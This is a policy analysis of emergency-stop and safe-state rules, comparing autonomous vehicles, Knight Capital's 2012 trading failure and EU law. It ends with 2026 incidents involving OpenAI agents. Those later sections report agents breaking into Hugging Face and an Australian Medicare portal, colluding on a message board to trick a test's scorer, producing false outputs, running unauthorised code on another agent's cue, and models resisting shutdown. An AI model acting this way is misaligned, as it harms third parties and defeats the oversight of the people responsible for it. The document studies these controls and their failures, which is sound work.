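The vehicle industry's closest term to "safe state" is "minimal risk condition". In the standard SAE J3016, as Koopman quotes it, this is a "stable stopped" condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. A manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition, such as pulling over, is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. The standard is also a set of definitions, and it includes a disclaimer that it isn't meant for deciding what is safe.

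The Cruise car would have met this definition if it had stayed where it first stopped, and so would most of the stalled Waymo cars. The definition concerns the risk of a crash and doesn't cover a person trapped under the car or an ambulance waiting behind it.

UN Regulation 157 adds a procedure for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver stays in the driver's seat but does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. The car slows down with its hazard lights on until it stops or the driver takes over.

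At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 46 metres to stop, or 213 metres altogether. At 130 km/h, it would cover 361 metres before it began to brake. The system has to be able to drive safely for that whole distance, so it must signal for help well before it reaches a place it can't handle.

The Regulation specifies what a system does when nobody responds, which the stop-button clause leaves open. But the ten seconds it allows are suited to a driver who has to look up from a film, and they don't depend on how soon harm would occur. The procedure also ends with the car stopped, possibly in a motorway lane.

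Because a driverless taxi has no driver to ask, the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles allow for a remote operator. The operator can help the vehicle, for instance by telling it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but cannot drive it, which is sensible when the connection may be slow or fail. But the operator may be busy with another car when the vehicle needs help. California's vehicle regulator seems to have recognised this problem. After the power cut, it said it was writing rules to ensure that remote drivers meet high standards of "responsiveness", Cyprus Mail reported.

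### What makes a halted state safe

A rule that requires a safe state has to identify the people it protects. In a fleet, "the system" in the stop-button clause could mean one car or the software that runs all 829. If it means the software, the provider would have to show that the streets remain usable when every car stops at once. The same question arises for systems that the clause does cover. If a fault forces 40 hospitals to switch off the same program for ranking emergency patients, each may have a good plan to bring in extra nurses, but they can't all hire the same nurses that night.

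The safest state in one place can be the most dangerous in another. Remote staff might need 30 seconds to look around a car that has just hit something. On a city street, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car in that time, and a 1 in 200 chance that somebody is lying under it. Moving at once is then five times as likely to hurt someone as waiting. On an unlit motorway, the chance of a second crash might be 1 in 50. If the chance that somebody is under the car is still 1 in 200, waiting is four times as dangerous as moving. A rule can't list every such situation, but it can require the manufacturer to compare the danger of staying with the danger of moving, and to specify what the car does when its sensor data don't show which is greater.

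The rule also has to specify who makes the choice. Cruise's engineers made it in advance, and the car's software applied it in a twentieth of a second, while the people who could have corrected it were still connecting. The European Parliament's exception for interference that would increase the risk, which was later dropped, also didn't specify who would judge the risk. A sensible rule would let the software stop the car without permission but require a person's approval before the car moves after hitting something that may be a pedestrian.

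That person doesn't have to work for the operator. Eight minutes after the Cruise collision, emergency responders asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian. The responders knew far more about her position than anyone watching a screen. In San Francisco, a company can also give firefighters control of a stalled car so they can move it. This is useful when the remote staff don't answer, but the city doesn't want its firefighters to spend time moving taxis during a disaster.

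Finally, a halted state can become unsafe over time, even if the system does nothing. A car stopped in a side street may bother nobody until an ambulance needs to get past, and its battery also runs down. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. Once its battery is flat, a car can no longer drive out of the way and has to be towed. The manufacturer should therefore have to state how long the halted state is expected to remain safe and what will happen before that time runs out. A car in traffic, for example, could move to a parking space while it still has enough charge.

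An operator can reduce the number of cars that need a safe place to stop by having fewer on the road when trouble is likely. Waymo tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, an online registry of incidents. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. The registry lists two cars that stalled, one of which blocked a flooded junction. A flood differs from a power cut, and the registry may have missed some cars, so the lower number doesn't prove that the precaution worked.

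## Trading algorithms and the duty to cancel orders

Software on stock exchanges has long acted faster than people can follow, and EU law has detailed rules on stopping it. The rules cover which orders a firm must be able to cancel, how soon an alarm must reach its staff, and which limits must work without human action. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after one of its programs traded out of control for 45 minutes. Knight was governed by American law, but its failure helps show what each EU rule could prevent.

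### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight accepted the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's program SMARS received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. Such a program needs a counter to track when the customer's order is complete. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, used to have one. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

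In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August the marker switched on Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders for customers whose requests had already been filled.

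From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks. The average rates were:

4,000,000 executions ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 executions a second

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

The order doesn't break the figures down by minute, and the true rates must have varied. The money figure is the rougher of the two because Knight's loss came from the shares it was left with and didn't build steadily over the 45 minutes.

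### The warnings and the failed repair

Between 8.01 and the exchange's opening at 9.30 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and contained the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Although the harm happened very fast, anyone who had understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to prevent it by taking a single server offline.

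Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in an internal account, so most of the 45 minutes passed after they knew something was wrong. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. According to the SEC, they lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

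In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse because customer orders on those servers then activated Power Peg too. Under the EU's stop-button clause, that repair would count as an intervention, so the safe-state requirement would not have covered it. Disconnecting all eight servers would have delayed genuine customer orders, since SMARS handled about 1% of American share trading, but it would not have required anyone to understand the fault.

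Knight did have a $2 million limit on the internal account's gross position, which could have stopped the program, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

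An American rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that stopped orders above a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses in its others. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

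### What a European firm must be able to do

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It would probably cover a program like SMARS. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, counts splitting a large order into smaller ones as algorithmic trading, but excludes programs that only choose which exchange receives an order.

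Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without this, it could not withdraw only a faulty program's orders. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the regulator ESMA, explains that the firm may use several switches and procedures instead of a single button for all its systems, as long as one decision by the firm can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them.

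Cancelling orders does not by itself stop a program from sending new ones. If a firm with Knight's fault used only the kill functionality, it would cancel the orders waiting at that moment, but the program could make 1,480 more trades in the next second. The firm also has to shut the program down, which Article 14 of the Regulation covers. It is sensible to block new orders first and then cancel the ones already sent.

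Article 16 requires the firm to monitor its algorithms in real time while they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that doesn't report to the trader must do this. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The people who receive them must respond "in a timely manner" and act as soon as possible, but the Regulation sets no time limit for their response.

At Knight's average rate, a program would make about 7,400 unwanted trades in five seconds. If a person then needed another minute to read the alert, decide and shut the program down, the total would be about 96,000. That is far fewer than Knight's 4 million, but preventing most of those 96,000 requires a limit that acts before any person does.

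### Limits that act first

Article 15 requires automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. Firms must block orders outside a set price range and orders of unusually large value or volume, and cap the number of messages they send. They must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. People set these limits beforehand, as they do the limits on where a Patriot battery may fire.

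Some of the checks would have done nothing at Knight. Its 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order wouldn't have blocked any of them. Knight already had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that caused the trouble.

The cap on repetition looks more promising, but its effect depends on what the firm counts as a repetition. If a firm allowed 500 repetitions and counted each small order as one, a program sending orders at Knight's average rate would switch itself off after about a third of a second. However, the Regulation lets the firm set the number, and a firm could count only each new customer order as a repetition. Power Peg would then have reached 212 repetitions and stayed under the cap.

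ESMA's 2026 briefing closes this gap with a more direct check. ESMA expects firms to compare the total of the small orders with the customer's original order, as well as checking each one separately. A program that had bought 1,000 shares for a customer who wanted 1,000 could not then buy any more. ESMA says the check is meant to avoid loops in the program, which is what happened at Knight. The briefing is not binding, but national supervisors are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

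The position of the check also matters. Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. A check inside SMARS might have relied on the same faulty count, whereas one at the point where orders left the firm could have compared them with what customers had ordered. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found a similar arrangement at many of the ten firms it covered. Their controls run on an internal server, which stops any order that breaks a limit from leaving.

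People can still defeat an automatic limit by overriding it. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but can be dismissed, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override or to avoid by splitting an order. The Regulation lets a firm send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade, and after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The Regulation requires these steps even though the firm may lose a good trade in a fast market while it waits.

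### Pending orders, completed trades and open positions

A firm that decides to stop can use its kill functionality to cancel orders that have not yet found a buyer or seller, but it cannot undo completed trades. The exchange can do so in limited cases. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which covers trading venues, lets an exchange cancel or revoke completed transactions if its own trading functions or its mechanisms for managing volatility malfunction. If a member's software is at fault, the exchange can cancel only unexecuted orders, for instance when the member is technically unable to delete them or the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

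Completed trades leave a firm with positions that can keep losing money after every program has stopped. When SMARS stopped sending orders, Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares and owed $3.15 billion of others. If the shares it owned had then fallen by 1% and the ones it owed had risen by 1%, it would have lost another $66.5 million. Closing these positions all at once might have pushed prices against it, and waiting left it exposed to further losses. This is why Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions as well as for shutting down the program.

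Article 14 also comes close to defining a safe state. A firm must be able to shut its system down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", so the test includes the effect on other market participants. Cancelling every order can fail this test if other traders depend on the firm to keep buying and selling. It can also hurt the firm. If a firm has bought €10 million of shares and cancels all its orders, including one that would protect it against a fall in their price, it keeps the shares but loses the protection. The power to cancel only some orders is useful here, provided staff have decided beforehand which ones to keep.

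The Regulation does little for people on the other side of a bad trade. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have and others got a better one, and stopping SMARS did not correct those prices.

### Halts across a whole market

An exchange can also use a circuit breaker, which stops trading for everyone when prices move too sharply. Draft rules in ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) set new requirements for circuit breakers. Exchanges would have to use trading halts, price limits or other mechanisms, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

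A circuit breaker protects investors from a faulty program even if the program's owner does nothing, but it only reacts to price moves. A halt triggered by a 10% move might have stopped trading in the 37 stocks that Knight dominated, but it would probably have missed many of the other 117, in which the firm was also building up unwanted positions.

AI may strengthen the case for market-wide controls. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports a 2026 warning from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, that AI agents might respond in similar ways to the same events and so make a market panic worse. The kill functionality offers weak protection against this, because each firm's program may be working as intended and no single firm has a reason to stop. Breeden said the Bank and its partners were considering whether to limit or stop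 trading across the market if this happened. She also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent. Firms were still using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, so market-wide controls would be a precaution rather than a response to a known failure.

Supervisors' evidence on existing controls is fairly encouraging. ESMA's briefing followed a 2024 exercise with national supervisors that was prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms in that exercise had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but the controls were not always robust. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, though some hadn't made clear who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. It worked from firms' documents, data and meetings, and its published findings don't mention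 the kill functionality, so they are stronger evidence that firms have limits than that their staff can stop a runaway program quickly.

### The trading rules beside the stop-button clause

Algorithmic trading is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, as ESMA confirms, even when the algorithm uses AI. The stop-button clause therefore doesn't apply to it, though the list is subject to annual review. The two rules differ on almost every point:

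| Point | EU trading rules | Stop-button clause |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate cancellation, alerts within five seconds | No time or standard |
| Pending actions | Firm can cancel any or all orders | No rule |
| Completed actions | Trades stand, firm plans for its positions | No rule, though Article 14(4)(d) covers reversing outputs |
| Condition after the stop | No disorderly trading | "Safe state", without a definition |
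| Faults too fast for people | Automatic limits on price, size, messages and repetition | No rule, though Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans |
| Restart | Designated staff re-enable a system that reached its repetition limit | No rule |
| Testing | Yearly, including at twice the recent peak volume | No test of the stop |

The greatest weakness of the trading rules is that, like the AI Act, they don't limit how long a person may take to decide whether to stop a system. Knight's staff saw the problem early and still spent most of the 45 minutes looking for its cause. A European firm must have a policy on using its kill functionality, but the Regulation doesn't specify what the policy should contain. A good policy would let staff stop the program before they know what is wrong with it.

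EU trading law permits systems that are faster than their overseers if they have automatic limits. This gives some support to the proportional reading of Article 14 of the AI Act, which would also permit such systems. But the trading rules list those limits and still require a way for a human to stop the system. Trading law therefore doesn't support a provider that relies on the proportional reading without building comparable limits.

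### When a decision is not an order

Such rules are unusually easy to apply to trading. Orders are uniform electronic messages, exchanges record whether each one is pending or complete, and every exchange can process an instruction to cancel. A trading firm can also state its risk in money. Most high-risk decisions have none of these features, so copying Article 12 into the AI Act would require many providers to cancel decisions that are never pending.

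Some automated decisions can be cancelled before they take effect, as unexecuted trading orders can, or could be if the system were designed for it. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Suppose such a system wrongly suspends payments to 3,000 families one afternoon, and the benefits office sends its payment file to the bank at midnight. Until then, the suspensions can still be withdrawn. If the provider has built a command to withdraw suspensions in bulk and has recorded which software version made each one, an official can cancel the faulty suspensions and leave the correct ones in place. The same applies to letters that a bank's recruitment filter has generated but not yet sent.

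After midnight the office faces a problem like Knight's open positions. It can pay the families on Wednesday, but some will already have missed their rent and may owe a late fee. The office would need a list of those affected and staff with authority to pay them and cover the fees. The provider and the office need to work out beforehand when a suspension can no longer be withdrawn and what they will do for the families after that. They can do this even if benefit decisions are not uniform.

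The objection holds where waiting is dangerous. An insulin pump can't hold a dose for an hour so that somebody can cancel it, and the dose can't be taken back once it is in the patient's body. The provider can still cap how much insulin the pump delivers in any hour, as a trading firm caps its orders. But a cap only catches faults that make the quantity too high. Knight's program bought more shares than its customers had ordered, which a computer can count. A system that refuses benefits to the wrong 20 people a day may refuse no more people than usual, so a cap on refusals wouldn't stop it.

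Knight also had a strong incentive to stop because it was losing its own money, yet it took 45 minutes. A benefits office that wrongly suspends payments saves money until somebody complains, so it has less incentive than Knight to look for the fault. The families therefore have more need of a rule that requires the office to look for it.

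## Late detection of AI agents in 2026

Knight's staff quickly saw that something was wrong. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took much longer in two incidents involving its AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In June 2026, one of its agents entered an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI did not learn of this until August. In July, other OpenAI agents spent three days breaking into another company's servers, and OpenAI traced the attack to them a week after it had ended. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during these incidents, but nobody who could give the order knew what the agents were doing.

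### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in isolated virtual computers, without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving notes for each other on an internal OpenAI service.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

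The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report. The last column counts days from the first access to Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they advise against stopping the test | −14 |
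| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline after an outage | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | −4 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | −3 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test entirely | 9 |
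| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a leftover version of the main model's family | 18 |

METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so their findings support the account of what the agents did but not of how OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) independently confirms that the intrusion happened over a weekend and that the company found it early the following week.

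### Where the time went

If the fault began when the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the time to harm was about 76 hours, because Hugging Face's systems first exposed secret information to them early on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 11 days after the fault began and 8 days too late to prevent the first harm. Human reaction speed was the obstacle for the Patriot crews, but not in this case. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, about four a minute if spread evenly over the three days.

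Noticing, the first part of the intervention time, took most of the 11 days. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. If the agents had not been active in OpenAI's systems after the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice them.

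Hugging Face noticed first but couldn't stop the agents, because it didn't know who was running them. It could only close the weaknesses they had used, replace stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines. A stop control held by a system's overseers doesn't help outsiders unless the two can find each other quickly. In this case, they were connected four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, based partly on credentials that both companies had found in their separate investigations.

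OpenAI had earlier chances to act but was slow to decide. On 27 June its on-call staff understood that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but advised that the test need not stop. Such behaviour may have looked like part of the exercise, since the test was of hacking skills. The team that had seen similar activity in late May had also not made its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. The time an organisation takes to notice a problem therefore has to include the time until the facts reach somebody with the authority to stop the system, which can be weeks after the first employee sees them.

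OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after repairing the service and blocking the weaknesses it knew about, but before it understood what the message board meant. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. The machinery rules require a deliberate restart after an emergency stop, and this restart was deliberate. A useful rule for agents would also require whoever approves the restart to know why the system misbehaved, or to keep it under tighter limits until they do.

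Sending the stop command probably took very little time, but stopping everything took days. OpenAI began stopping the active tests on 19 July and blocked them all the next day. By 23 July it had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible and of models derived from it. Four days later it found another version still running. A company may have many copies of a model working on different tasks, so it needs a reliable list of them to be sure it has stopped them all. Researchers have also found in experiments that some models may resist being stopped, which could delay a shutdown further.

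OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task. It should shorten the last part of the intervention time, but it would not have helped Hugging Face on 19 July, because the attack had ended six days earlier.

### Faster alarms and automatic stops

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning that its most capable models produce while they work, and alerts staff when it indicates dangerous behaviour. It aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the responders had evidence of real misbehaviour but did not pause the test. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it if the alert counted as severe.

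An hour is much shorter than 11 days but may still be too long, because on 11 July agents posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the first exposure. The alarm therefore has to come before the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before, which would have left ample time. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the next incident because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight.

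Monitoring also depends on records and alarms that the agents can't alter. According to Greenblatt, agents had deliberately produced false outputs in more than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined. These were easily spotted tests of the method, and the investigators found no successful change to the original transcripts. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. An overseer who relies on such a tool may need a second alarm that the agents can't access.

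Automatic limits could prevent some harm even if nobody noticed a fault. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents driving the attack had also used unusually large amounts of computing effort on their tasks. A limit on effort, like a trading firm's cap on repetitions, would have ended some of these runs. It would also have made the test less informative, because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability.

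OpenAI is training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is impossible. This training is useful but can't replace a stop imposed from outside. Some agents refused to join the attack, but another hesitated to run unauthorised code and then ran it when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert, which would help when staff miss one at night or on a weekend.

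### Eighty-four days to report the Medicare breach

The second incident began on 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September:

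18 June to 12 August = 55 days

12 August to 10 September = 29 days

The first figure is an upper limit, because OpenAI may have learned of the breach shortly before recording it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

By August there was probably nothing left to stop. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access or had seen patient records. Detecting the intrusion was still useful because the agency could fix the weakness before somebody else used it and check what the agent had read. The intrusion went unnoticed for 55 days, and OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 before contacting those affected. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand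 more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email the breach might never have come to light.

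OpenAI found the breach by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search now covers tests back to November 2025, involves about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Searching old records can reveal whom to warn, but it comes too late to prevent the incidents it finds.

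A later case suggests that live monitoring helps. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet use. As a result, it alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, but the agent had already got in when OpenAI sent the warning.

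### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The stop-button clause would probably not have applied to either incident, even if it had already been in force, because it covers only high-risk systems. Chapter V of the AI Act deals separately with general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and can be built into many products. An agent is usually a system built on such a model.

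Article 55 applies to the most powerful of these models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 55 doesn't explicitly require a means of stopping the model while it runs.

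The Code of Practice of July 2025 comes closer. It is a voluntary guide to these duties, and OpenAI has signed it. The Code treats the loss of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model as a systemic risk that companies must assess. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must reduce them before going further, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code also suggests incident monitoring as a safeguard where many agents interact. These measures could lead a company to build a good stop control, but the Code doesn't set a time limit for halting an agent or describe the state to leave it in.

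A company that has signed the Code must send the authorities a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the Medicare breach had qualified, the report would have been due by about 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email. But the 55 days before the company knew wouldn't have counted towards the deadline. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, but its rule would have the same weakness unless it also required companies to look for incidents.

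Chapter V may not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built solely for scientific research. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. Article 55 may therefore have applied to only one of the two models used in the attack.

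Two arguments support a narrower exemption. The first is that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real servers. However, the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its tests to stay isolated. The second is that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk can start well before release, because the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. This argument is much weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell than for one on its way to the market.

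### When an agent falls under Article 14

The Act has no separate category for agents. Article 14 covers an agent if it is intended for a use on the high-risk list, such as recruitment, or if it is a safety component of a product whose AI remains under the Act's high-risk rules. The provider defines the intended use in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold for booking travel therefore doesn't become high-risk if it breaks into a hospital's computer without being told to. This is a serious gap, since the harm in both incidents came from actions that OpenAI had not intended.

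A deployer can bring an agent under Article 14 by changing its purpose. If the bank buys a general office agent and uses it to reject job applicants, the bank counts as the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and must comply with the stop-button clause. But the agent may run on the seller's servers and have started tasks that the bank can't see. The seller must normally give the bank information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. In that case the bank should choose another product, because it would be responsible for a stop control that it might be unable to build.
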